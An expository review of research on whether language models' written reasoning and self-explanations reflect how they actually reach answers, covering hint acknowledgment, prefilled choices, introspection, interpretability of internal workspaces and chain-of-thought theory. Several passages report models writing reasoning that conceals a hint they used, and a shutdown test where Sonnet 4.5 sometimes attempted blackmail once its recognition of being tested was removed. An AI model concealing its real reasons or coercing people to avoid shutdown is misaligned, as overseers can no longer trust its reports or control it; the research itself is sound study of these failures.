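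*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared when an answer became readable inside a model with when it appeared in the text. Across nine models and seven sets of problems, the two matched at 62% of steps. The figure varied much more between tasks than between models. In most of the mismatches, the internal signal had stopped changing while the model continued to write. However, Li and colleagues counted a model as committed once it gave the correct answer a probability of 30%. Their results were stable at thresholds from 10% to 50%, but a model that gives one answer a 30% probability may well give another a higher one.

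### Do larger models settle earlier?

Most of these experiments used small models. Boppana and colleagues studied two much larger ones, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. They used probes, forced the models to answer early, and used another model to identify when the reasoning pointed to an answer.

On MMLU, whose questions mostly require recall, the first two methods could often identify the final answer from the start, long before the reader could. On 215 of 522 questions, the probe's confidence for DeepSeek-R1 was at least 90% before the reasoning began and stayed there throughout. One of these questions asked what "New World Order" meant. The model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction stayed the same. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three methods started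 near chance and improved gradually. For DeepSeek-R1, they improved at almost the same rate.

Another MMLU question asked for the output of a line of Python 3 code. The probe came to predict an answer based on Python 2, with 90% confidence. At step 38 of the reasoning, the model identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction moved to another option. DeepSeek-R1 also wrote fewer reconsiderations and changes of direction when the probe was confident throughout, about 20 per thousand steps compared with 45 otherwise, so the doubts in its reasoning at least partly reflected real uncertainty. *Reasoning Theater*, a summary by Goodfire, the company behind the study, calls the unnecessary reasoning "performative" but says that the word isn't meant to imply deception.

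In the DeepSeek-R1 family, answers to MMLU questions were readable earlier in larger models, probably because those models had already learned more of the answers. Size seems to have the opposite effect on multi-step problems. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) edits single steps in the reasoning of 25 open models as they track a series of swaps. The larger models' answers depended more on the written steps, and no model of up to 14 billion parameters could solve the longer problems without them.

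Outside researchers usually can't probe closed models, but they can often turn the reasoning off. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 moral scenarios to five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, with reasoning off (or at its minimum) and on. Of these experiments, this one most resembles the two-response studies of moral dilemmas. Depending on the model, reasoning changed 1–9% of verdicts. It more often changed the ethical theory the model named in support of its verdict, doing so in 9–19% of scenarios.

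Steady verdicts with changing justifications are what Haidt would expect from people. But the average amount of reasoning ranged from 33 tokens for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen3.5, and 33 tokens is barely enough to reconsider anything. When Madur asked each question three times under the same conditions, the verdict varied in up to 7 of the 100 scenarios and the named theory in 4 to 22, so much of the apparent effect of reasoning could be ordinary variation between attempts.

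## Do language models defend choices they did not make?

When a model keeps its verdict but cites a different theory to support it, the theory may have had little to do with the verdict. To find out, researchers need cases where they know what determined the choice. The Lund group created such cases by handing people the wrong photograph. It is easy to do this with a language model, because a developer can write the first words of the model's answer, which is called prefilling, and let the model continue.

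Anthropic tested whether a model would defend a choice it had not made in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food. Where the model had a clear preference, they asked again and began its answer with the option it had rejected. The model went on to argue for that option in 88% of cases and stopped there in 11%. In the one remaining case it backtracked, but only to say that it had no preferences.

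The researchers also prefilled false statements, such as the wrong capital city, and choices that made no sense for the person described, such as a cost-of-living campaigner choosing to raise food prices. The model argued for these only 3% of the time, and nearly always corrected itself or stopped.

The researchers also examined the model's activations just after the planted choice, using a technique that lists the words an internal state makes a model more likely to produce. When the choice went against the model's own preference, the word "BUT" appeared strongly. It was much weaker in the control conditions and in a version of the model from before its training as an assistant. The activations contained a sign of conflict that the model's answer didn't mention.

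### How close is this to choice blindness?

Like the people in the photograph experiment, the model gives fluent reasons for an option it had turned down. The unspoken "BUT" may also have a human counterpart, since people's pupils widened at the wrong picture even when they said nothing. But the test doesn't show whether the model could have reported the conflict if asked.

Unlike Sonnet 4.5, people in the photograph experiment had just made a choice that they could remember. The model had given its preference separately, so the only choice in its context when it continued the answer was the planted one. It had also been trained to continue text, and the most likely continuation of "Option B" is a case for option B. The controls show that a model can resist this pressure, but there is no good case for a wrong capital city, whereas a debater could make a good case for either side on cheap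 food.

The model's argument also needn't be a false report about how it chose. "I chose her because she smiled" is a claim about the speaker, but a sentence about how cheap food helps poor families may just be a true statement about food prices. The 88% figure measures how readily the model supplies reasons for a choice it wouldn't have made. It is evidence of false reports only where the model presents those reasons as its own.

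*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a test in which the cause of the choice is better known. Each token is drawn at random, so chance can decide which of several options a model writes. The researchers let the draw settle a choice in a game and put the result into the conversation. The model's later preference matched that choice in about 99% of cases, and its explanations also depended on which option had been drawn. These explanations can't account for why the draw produced one option rather than another, although the model might have had a reason for making some options more likely. When the researchers put both a secret choice and a reason for it into the context beforehand, the model reported that reason correctly.

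### Telling a model that it chose the other option

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) came closer to the original card trick. Fifteen models compared two AI-written responses, picked one and explained why. Wu then told each model, without any pressure, that it had preferred the other response, and asked it to elaborate. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 called response A "unhelpful and repetitive." When told that it had preferred A, it praised A for addressing the user's request directly.

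In the main experiment, nine of the fifteen models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. People did much worse on a similar task, noticing only 9% of the swaps. But they saw only the response they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it, while the models still had their original answers in the conversation. A fairer comparison would let people look back at what they had written.

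Wu also ran a version in which the models first gave only a letter, with no reasons. Acceptance of the false claim rose significantly in four models, most of all in DeepSeek-R1, where it went from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models caught nearly every false claim whether or not they had given reasons. Wu's suggestion that models detect the switch by shallow text matching may therefore be right for some models but not all.

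Even in this version, the model's original letter contradicted the false claim, so a model that accepted the claim may have been deferring to the user. Deference was common. When Wu described the model's choice correctly but said that the other response was much better, the median acceptance rate across 13 models was 91.4%. Some people who kept quiet about the wrong photograph may also have been deferring to the experimenter.

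Language models treat an answer differently when it is presented as their own. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran and colleagues (2025) found that a model was more likely to keep its first answer when it could see that answer. When the answer was attributed to another model, seeing it made no significant difference. The model then switched answers 33.2% of the time with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden. People also seem to be less critical of arguments they think are their own.

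### Asking whether the model meant it

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked Claude models to read a sentence and say what word came to mind, but he prefilled the model's answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread." When he then asked whether the model had meant to say that word, it typically replied that it was an accident.

Lindsey repeated the test after adding a pattern representing bread to the model's activations while it read the sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 now disowned the word less often. In one example, it claimed the word and explained why bread had come to mind, then backed away from its strange explanation. In another, with a different word, the explanation was more plausible and the model stood by it. Adding the pattern for an unrelated word had less effect, and adding the matching pattern only after the prefilled word didn't have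 a similar effect.

The model therefore used both the text and its activations from before the word appeared to judge whether it had meant the word, somewhat as a person might remember what they were about to say. This ability is unreliable. When Lindsey told Opus 4.1 that he might insert a thought and asked whether it noticed one, it detected and named the inserted concept only about 20% of the time, even under the best conditions. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) replicated this kind of detection in two large open models, but found that they tended to guess "apple" unless the inserted concept was strong enough.

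Three differences could explain why Opus 4.1 disowned planted words while Sonnet 4.5 defended planted preferences. They are different models, a random word is easier to recognize as a mistake than a reasonable policy, and nobody asked Sonnet 4.5 whether it had meant its choice. Asking would help show whether Sonnet 4.5 can report the conflict the researchers found in its activations.

### Adding 36 and 59

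A model can also misdescribe how it reached an answer that nobody interfered with. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by parallel shortcuts, then said it had carried the one. Its training text contains many explanations of carrying and presumably none of these shortcuts. Nisbett and Wilson thought people explain themselves in much the same way.

Carrying the one is also a reasonable answer to a slightly different question, how to add 36 and 59. The model's reply is a false report only if the model interpreted the question as being about its own computation. Even if it didn't, the reply would still mislead a user who wanted to know how the model works.

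Barez and colleagues recount a more worrying case from the same research team, which gave a model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that seemed to arrive at 4, but its internal computation showed that it had worked backward, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would produce 4. Unlike the story about carrying, this false account appeared as the reasoning that led to the answer.

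### How often do models admit to using a hint?

To measure how common this is, researchers add hints to many questions, as Mirtaheri and Belkin did, and count how often a model that switches to the hinted answer mentions the hint in its reasoning. In an early study of this kind, which resembles Nisbett and Wilson's study of stockings, Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed models examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position on a new question, but their explanations never mentioned it.

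In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints in only 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) found that 12 open-weight models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of 10,276 changed answers, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1's rate in that study was 74.8%. Young attributes the increase to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment, and possible updates to the model, so the higher figures don't show that models have become more candid.

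The rate also depended on the hint:

| What the hint told the model | How often its reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this was the answer | 53.9% |
| A tag marked this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had taken this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

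The models were least likely to acknowledge the false claim about their own past choice. When they switched to the answer they had supposedly given before, they usually justified it without acknowledging that claim.

These rates depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgment. In Young's main method, another model judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint, which put acknowledgment of the professor at 53.9%. A second method, which began with a search for telltale phrases, put it at 97.3%. If a model mentioned the professor's opinion but then argued as if it made no difference, the two methods would classify the response differently.

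Young also found words related to the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers, and suggested that models suppress the information. The gap isn't strong evidence of suppression, because a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning. But someone who reads only the answer usually won't learn about the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that reasoning may leave out a hint because it is incomplete, without being unfaithful. They took reasoning that models had written after seeing a hint but that didn't mention it, and paired it with the original question, without the hint. They then calculated:

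effect through the reasoning = p(hinted answer | q, c<sub>hint</sub>) − p(hinted answer | q, c)

Here q is the question without the hint, c<sub>hint</sub> is the reasoning the model wrote with the hint, and c is the reasoning it wrote without the hint. In the small models they mainly studied, a professor's hint had a positive effect, so the reasoning carried some of the hint's influence even though it never mentioned the hint. They also had the models try each question many times. With 16 attempts, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor was close to 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. More attempts made little difference with the other kinds of hint.

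This is a good reason to think that such reasoning affects the answer. It is a weaker reason to trust the reasoning as a report of how the model reached that answer, because a reader who sees one attempt still won't know that the professor's opinion changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava's automated judge was also poor at recognizing mentions of the hint, though their comparisons with other tests of faithfulness still held when they kept only reasoning that contained none of the hint's words.

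Researchers can also plant the influence in the model's reasoning. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts thoughts such as an instruction to avoid Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name. It concludes that inserted thoughts can change a model's answer without the model disclosing their influence.

### Naming the factor that mattered most

Hints are artificial, and a model might be better at describing how it weighs ordinary considerations. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had four families of models choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software tools. Each option had four attributes, rated low, medium or high. After choosing, the model named the attribute that had mattered most.

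The researchers inferred what had actually mattered from each model's other choices. They estimated the probability p of choosing option A with:

log[p / (1 − p)] = β<sub>0</sub> + Σ<sub>f</sub> β<sub>f</sub>d<sub>f</sub>

Here d<sub>f</sub> is how many levels better A is than B on attribute f, β<sub>f</sub> is the weight the model gives that attribute, and β<sub>0</sub> is any general preference for the option labeled A. Suppose a model gives efficacy a weight of 1.2 and safety a weight of 0.9. If drug A is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on safety, safety contributes more to the choice (1.8 against 1.2), even though its weight is lower.

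The formula predicted 80.4% of new choices, but the attribute the model named matched the one with the largest inferred contribution only 61.0% of the time. Mismatches were more common when the top two contributions were close, occurring 42% of the time when they were most similar and 11% when they were furthest apart. But the formula did better in a direct test. In 314 cases where the two disagreed, removing the attribute the formula had picked changed the choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the attribute the model had named.

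Freedman and Toni also asked the same models, in a fresh conversation, to score how decisive each attribute was without making a choice. The models identified the inferred factor 61.3% of the time, almost exactly as often as when they had just chosen. Similarly, outsiders in Nisbett and Wilson's job-applicant study did as well as the people who had made the judgment, though in the later study of homes and movies, participants did better than observers. However, a fresh copy of a model isn't really an outsider, because it shares all the model's dispositions.

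### Changing an opinion to match an essay

People who accept a choice they did not make as their own sometimes come to prefer it. In *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025), later published in *PNAS*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues looked for something similar in GPT-4o. They had it write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, then asked for its true opinion of him and told it not to base its answer on the essay. Its opinion moved toward whichever side it had argued.

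In studies, people change their opinions more, or only, when they think they chose to write the essay. The researchers therefore ordered GPT-4o to write a particular essay in some trials. In others, they told it that it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful. Compared with writing about an unrelated topic, writing a favorable essay raised its rating of Putin by 0.95 standard deviations without a choice and 1.24 with one. Writing a critical essay lowered the rating by 0.81 without a choice and 1.09 with one. Differences in essay quality, as rated by another model, didn't explain the effect of choice.

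Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first part of the study but sometimes supplied the essay themselves. GPT-4o's opinion shifted even when it hadn't written the essay, which is a strong objection to explaining the basic shift by a wish to be consistent. This doesn't explain why offering a choice made the shift larger, but Cummins and colleagues point out that small changes in wording can have large effects on a model. Testing many ways of offering a choice would help to show whether wording was the reason. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Cummins et al.*, answer that they claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance, and that new data rebut the criticism.

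### Confabulation or imitation?

A model that gives a false account of itself may be confabulating, or it may be imitating what people usually write when asked for a reason. Researchers could test which by changing the model's internal state while keeping the text the same. If the explanation changes to match the new state, the model is drawing on that state, even if inaccurately. If the explanation stays the same, it probably comes from the text and from what the model has learned about how people explain themselves. In the addition case, researchers could disable the shortcuts, let the model reach 95 in some other way, and ask again how it got the answer. If it still described carrying the one, that would suggest imitation.

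Lindsey's conditions for introspection are stricter. The model's description must be accurate and must depend on the state it describes. The model must not merely infer that state from its earlier output, and it must have registered the state internally before putting it into words. Lindsey acknowledges that his experiments don't directly show that models meet this last condition.

The model in the "bread" experiment only partly passed this test. Its claim that it had meant the word depended on its activations, but its explanation of why the word had come to mind was wrong, because Lindsey had inserted the concept. Similarly, people in the hypnosis experiment felt real disgust and invented a reason for it. But if Nisbett and Wilson are right that people explain themselves using theories they share with everyone else, human confabulation is partly imitation too.

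## Is a single forward pass the intuitive part and written reasoning the deliberate part?

So far, the comparison with people has equated a model's forward pass with intuition and its chain of thought with deliberation. Early experiments on language models seemed to support this.

### Trick questions for early models

In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) described the models of the time as System 1 thinkers, at least on the surface. They added that a model could do something like System 2 thinking by using its own text much as people use a notepad.

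Researchers tested ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4, and 455 people on new problems like the bat-and-ball problem. *Just Like Your Brain, ChatGPT Solves Problems Better When It Slows Down* (Reese, 2023) gives another example. The number of lilies in a lake doubles every day, and they cover the whole lake after 10 days. How long did they take to cover half of it? The correct answer is nine days, though five is tempting.

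| Who answered | Correct | Tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% |
| Same, told to use algebra | 28% | 29% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% |
| Same, told not to explain | 88% | 10% |

The smallest models rarely gave the tempting wrong answer, but only because they usually didn't understand the question. GPT-1, for example, gave "a lot" as one of its answers. The tempting mistakes became common as the models improved, then much rarer with ChatGPT.

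When the researchers told GPT-3 to use algebra, it wrote out its reasoning every time. Its correct answers rose by 23 percentage points, but its less predictable mistakes rose by 28, so reasoning often replaced one wrong answer with another. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* found that most of early models' wrong answers on a set of classic tasks didn't come from the biases that mislead people. GPT-3.5 showed human-like biases most often, but in only 21.7% of cases.

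ChatGPT-4 did almost as well when it couldn't write out any reasoning, which is harder to reconcile with the simple pairing. Hagendorff and colleagues concluded that it had well-developed intuitions, perhaps from seeing many similar problems in training. In support of this, GPT-3's accuracy on problems like the one about the lilies rose from 12% to 92% after it saw seven solved examples. But all those problems can be solved by subtracting one from the total time.

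Practice is a less convincing explanation for how well ChatGPT-4 handled questions with a false premise, because these questions vary much more. For example, when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people say two, forgetting that it was Noah. ChatGPT-4 answered 88% of such questions correctly, compared with 18% for GPT-3.

Another possibility is that ChatGPT-4 worked out some answers without writing anything. Hagendorff and colleagues ruled this out because they thought the models lacked a mechanism for it. As Kosinski told Reese, "Those models do not have internal reasoning loops." But a network can take several steps in a row without a loop, because each layer in a forward pass can use the results of the layers before it.

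*Deep and shallow thinking in a single forward pass* tested models on cognitive reflection problems without letting them write any reasoning. Early layers seemed to favor the tempting answer even when the model went on to give the correct one. This looks like deliberation correcting an intuition within a single pass. But the study used the logit lens, which is less reliable in early layers, so the early preference may partly be an artifact of the method.

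### Deliberation as a chain of quick steps

The pairing also assumes that deliberation and intuition are made of different things. On Evans and Stanovich's definition, Type 2 processing depends on working memory, but working memory only stores things, so something else has to supply and act on its contents. To multiply 17 by 24 in your head, you might work out 10 × 24 = 240 and 7 × 24 = 168, then add them to get 408. If 7 × 24 is too hard, you can split it into 7 × 20 and 7 × 4. Eventually you reach steps whose answers come to mind automatically. The calculation is deliberate because you hold some results in mind while you work out others, and keep track of the original problem.

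On this view, Type 2 thinking consists largely of Type 1 processes chained together through working memory. This describes a language model better than a theory with two separate systems, because a model has no second network that takes over when it starts to reason, and the text it writes stores the intermediate results. Writing can therefore split a problem too hard for one forward pass into steps that are each easy enough.

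Chaining steps together doesn't remove the biases in each step. Someone who knows that first impressions can mislead still has to notice when to distrust one, which often happens automatically.

Prystawski and Goodman (2025), in *Thinking fast, slow, and everywhere in between in humans and language models*, found evidence of this kind of chaining in people. Participants learned how five lights in a row were connected: each neighboring pair was either always in the same state or always in opposite states. They then predicted the state of one light from another up to four steps away. Half had only five seconds for each prediction.

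The researchers expected hurried people to do fairly well on neighboring lights, which they had practiced, and much worse on the others. Instead, time pressure made people less accurate at every distance, and the drop was slightly larger for neighboring lights. Prystawski and Goodman suggest that hurried people still go through the same steps but make more errors at each one. Because two errors cancel out, a prediction is correct whenever the number of errors is even. If the chance of an error at each step is e, the chance of a correct prediction n steps away is:

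p(correct) = [1 + (1 − 2e)<sup>n</sup>] / 2

With e = 0.1, people would be right 90% of the time about a neighboring light and 70% about one four steps away. If hurrying doubled e to 0.2, these would fall to 80% and 56%. The researchers imitated hurrying in small language models by reading each step's prediction from an earlier layer, which leaves less computation for each step.

This experiment suggests that deliberation can speed up without stopping. It doesn't explain why hurried people rely more on their beliefs when they judge an argument, because the task with the lights had no tempting wrong answer.

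### Reading words that a model doesn't write

The strongest evidence against equating a forward pass with intuition comes from Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the study that found the unspoken "BUT" in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper draws on global workspace theory, which holds that many specialized processes in the brain run separately and automatically, and that a small amount of information enters a shared workspace where they can all use it. People can report this information, hold it in mind and reason with it.

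The researchers looked for something similar in language models with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. It estimates which words the activations at a given layer are preparing the model to say. To build it, the researchers calculated how a small change in those activations would affect the last layer, both at the same point in the text and later on. They averaged the result over a thousand texts, which separates a general readiness to say a word from the effects of one particular text:

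J<sub>ℓ</sub> = E[∂h<sub>final,t′</sub> / ∂h<sub>ℓ,t</sub>]

Here h<sub>ℓ,t</sub> is the model's activations at layer ℓ and position t, h<sub>final,t′</sub> is its activations in the last layer at that position or a later one, and E is the average. To read a new set of activations, the researchers multiply it by J<sub>ℓ</sub> and apply the model's output step, which gives a ranked list of words. They use the term "J-space" for the part of the activations that a few of these words can account for. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in any layer's activations.

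The lists often include words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 did three steps of arithmetic in order within a single forward pass when it calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The number 21 reached the top of the list about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 followed at about 79%, and the answer, 49, came near the end.

The researchers also tested the effect of changing these words. As Sonnet 4.5 read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is," its J-space contained "spider." When they replaced "spider" with "ant," its answer changed from 8 to 6. Such swaps produced the expected new answer to 70% of 50 similar questions. In another test, they used a separate method to find the whole pattern of activations that represented the unstated concept. Most of the pattern lay outside the J-space, but swapping the outside part changed the answer only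 28% of the time, compared with 61% for the part inside the J-space.

### Using the same fact in two ways

If everything a model did went through the J-space, the J-space wouldn't distinguish deliberate from automatic processing. To test whether everything does, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in languages such as Spanish, without naming the language, and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space.

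| Task | Usual answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Yes | Yes |

For the last task, the researchers had inserted a French sentence into the Spanish. Across eight passages, the swap almost always changed the answers to the first three kinds of question and had little effect on the other two tasks. *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face about the study, suggests that the model has at least two routes for using the same fact, one that supports automatic language processing and another that makes the fact available for reports and flexible reasoning.

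A second experiment used text with lines of a fixed length. To break each line in the right place, the model has to track how many characters are in it. The model did this well with no sign of a number in its J-space. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers appeared there, and the model answered 46. Changing J-space numbers in the forties to the corresponding ones in the sixties changed its answer to 65 but had no effect on where it broke lines. The model therefore brought the count into its J-space when it had to report it, much as a driver might start paying attention to a habitual movement when someone asks how to do it.

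*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes an experiment that comes closer to people's ability to override an intuition. Anthropic researchers based it on a test proposed by Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory. The model read a passage that mentioned croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, then had to name either the country it implied or a different one. When the researchers removed "France" from the earlier layers of the J-space, the model could still name France, but it was about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to avoid it. Holding back the obvious answer seems to have depended on the J-space in a way that giving it didn't.

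The researchers then removed the ten strongest J-space words at each position and tested Sonnet 4.5 on 14 tasks. It could still classify a text's sentiment, judge whether a sentence was grammatical, find an answer in a passage and recall facts for multiple-choice questions. But when they removed the words from the most layers, its accuracy fell to near zero on questions that required an unstated intermediate step, like the one about the spider.

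Some of the results don't match what people would call automatic. Removing the J-space words also impaired translation and trivia questions without answer options, although fluent bilinguals often translate with little effort. The researchers acknowledge they can't predict whether a new task will need the J-space. They suggest defining a task as automatic for a model if it doesn't need the J-space. Under that definition, it can't be a discovery that automatic tasks don't need the J-space. The language and line-length experiments are better evidence, because the researchers had decided in advance which tasks should be automatic.

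Removing J-space words hurt the model's performance on arithmetic word problems much less when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. The researchers think the model was writing down what it would otherwise have had to hold in its J-space. This is what we would expect if text serves as working memory. But they never removed a word the model was likely to write next, so an intermediate result was protected when the model wrote it down but not when the model had to use it silently. This may explain some of the difference.

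### How much is it like human working memory?

People's deliberation depends on a limited resource, and the J-space is limited too. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present in the J-space at any one time, and only one or two in any single layer. With lists of related words, such as animals, almost every word appeared, including ones the model hadn't read yet, so it was probably representing the category rather than remembering each word. The model also had trouble doing multi-step arithmetic in its J-space while holding another concept in mind, though Dehaene and Naccache describe the effect as moderate.

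| | Human working memory | J-space | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can hold | Three or four items | About six unrelated words | As much text as the model can take in |
| How long it lasts | Seconds, without effort | One forward pass, though later passes can look back at it | As long as the text remains in the input |
| What it contains | Words, images and other kinds of thought | Mostly concepts with a name | Words |

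A person can keep working on a thought held in working memory, because activity in the brain can loop. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so to think for longer, a model has to write something and continue from there. But attention lets it retrieve activations it computed much earlier in the text, and these don't fade as a person's memory does.

The J-space may also make the model's thinking seem more verbal than it is. The lens can only find concepts that correspond to a single token, and its list shows which concepts are present but not how they relate. "Spider" and "legs" could come from a thought about a spider's legs or from two separate thoughts. The researchers can't interpret some of the lists.

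Outside experts accept the main finding more readily than the interpretation. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of models, reports in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that he replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He is convinced that models have a working memory for intermediate results, but thinks they don't always use it and that the lens only approximates it.

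In the same collection, Patrick Butlin and colleagues question whether there is one workspace. Different kinds of information might become available to the rest of the network through separate mechanisms, and the lens would group them together because they all affect what the model says. If so, comparing the J-space to a single working memory would be misleading, although a forward pass would still include more than automatic processing. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* objects that the J-space is an unfalsifiable way to track consciousness. But the comparison with deliberation depends only on what happens to the model's answers when researchers change the J-space, so it doesn't require the model to be conscious.

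### Silent reasoning and automatic writing

Written reasoning can also be automatic. With its J-space suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 could still write fluently about its own thinking, though in more mechanical language. GPT-3 produced algebra whenever the researchers asked for it, but most of its answers were still wrong. If "wait, let me check" often came before good answers in a model's training, the model may write those words automatically, without checking anything. That could be why some models keep expressing doubts long after their answer has stopped changing.

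Silent reasoning also affects how we should interpret experiments that predict a model's answer before it writes its reasoning. Such a prediction is evidence only that the answer came before the written reasoning. The model may have recalled the answer, or it may have worked it out over several layers. Someone who does a sum in their head and then writes down the steps they took also has the answer before they write, but they aren't rationalizing, because those steps produced the answer.

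One of Anthropic's safety tests shows how a thought the model hasn't written down can later appear in its written reasoning. Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, learned that an executive who planned to shut it down that day was having an affair. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its J-space as it read, and in 71% of attempts it then wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. It never tried to blackmail the executive. When the researchers removed such words from the J-space, the model called the situation a test in only 3% of attempts and tried blackmail in 13 of 180.

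The drop from 71% to 3% isn't surprising, because the lens identifies directions that make a model more likely to say particular words. The change in behavior is better evidence that the model's silent recognition of the test had influenced what it did. In those cases, the reason it would normally have written down was at least part of the real reason. But after the removal, the model still refused in more than nine out of ten attempts, usually arguing that blackmail is wrong. The experiment didn't test whether that reason also caused it to refuse.

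## When does the written reasoning decide the answer?

A language model can compute some answers before it writes the justification, but only if one forward pass is enough. If a problem needs more steps than that, the model may lean toward an answer before it writes, but it can't have worked the answer out yet.

### Problems too long for one pass

Suppose five boxes, A to E, each contain a different object, and someone repeatedly swaps the contents of two boxes. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) includes a similar task. If an apple starts in A and the swaps are A–E, B–C, C–E and A–C, the apple moves to E, stays there during the second swap, moves to C and returns to A. A model that writes down the apple's position after every swap only has to apply the next swap to that position, so it can follow a very long list of swaps.

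A model that writes no reasoning must process the whole list in a fixed number of layers. It can save layers by working on several parts of the list at once. There are only 120 ways to rearrange five objects, so combining two rearrangements into one is easy. The model could combine neighboring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes 10 rounds for 1,024 swaps and 20 for about a million. But the number of rounds grows with the length of the list while the number of layers stays fixed, so this method also fails on a long enough list.

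With two boxes, the objects have changed places only if the number of swaps is odd, so there is a shortcut to the answer. A shortcut for five objects is unlikely because it would also work for a large family of other tracking problems, all of which can be converted into tracking five or more objects, according to *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025).

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) describes the limit using two classes of problems. TC<sup>0</sup> contains the problems that reasonably small circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. NC<sup>1</sup> lets the number of layers grow with the logarithm of the input's length, as the rounds of pairing do. In one pass, a transformer (the type of network behind nearly all current language models) can solve only problems in TC<sup>0</sup>. Tracking five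 objects is among the hardest problems in NC<sup>1</sup>. If the two classes differ, as most theorists believe, no transformer can track five objects through lists of every length in one pass. A transformer can do so if it writes a number of steps proportional to the length of the list, but a number that grows only logarithmically adds little to what it can solve.

In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) prove similar limits for evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. They also show that a transformer with only five layers could write out correct working for arithmetic expressions of any length, provided the numbers in them come from a fixed finite set. Writing a token feeds a result back into the first layer, so the effective depth of the computation grows with the length of the text.

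These limits depend on an unproved assumption. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, note that nobody has even ruled out that TC<sup>0</sup> contains every problem a computer can solve in polynomial time. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, have since proved a result that doesn't need the assumption:

CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)<sup>1+ε</sup>)

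Here CoT(r(n)) is the set of yes-or-no problems that transformers can solve by writing about r(n) steps for an input of length n. The result holds for any ε above zero and any well-behaved r(n) that is at least n. So there are problems that a transformer can solve with n<sup>1.01</sup> steps but not with n steps or with none. The proof doesn't show that tracking swaps is one of these problems.

All of this concerns inputs of unlimited length, and real models have dozens of layers. If each layer could do one round of pairing, a 64-layer model could in principle handle any list anyone would ever give it. Lijie Chen and colleagues proved another limit without relying on an unproved assumption. But Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, calculates that for one 28-layer model this limit applies only to prompts whose length in tokens is a number with over 10<sup>34</sup>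 digits.

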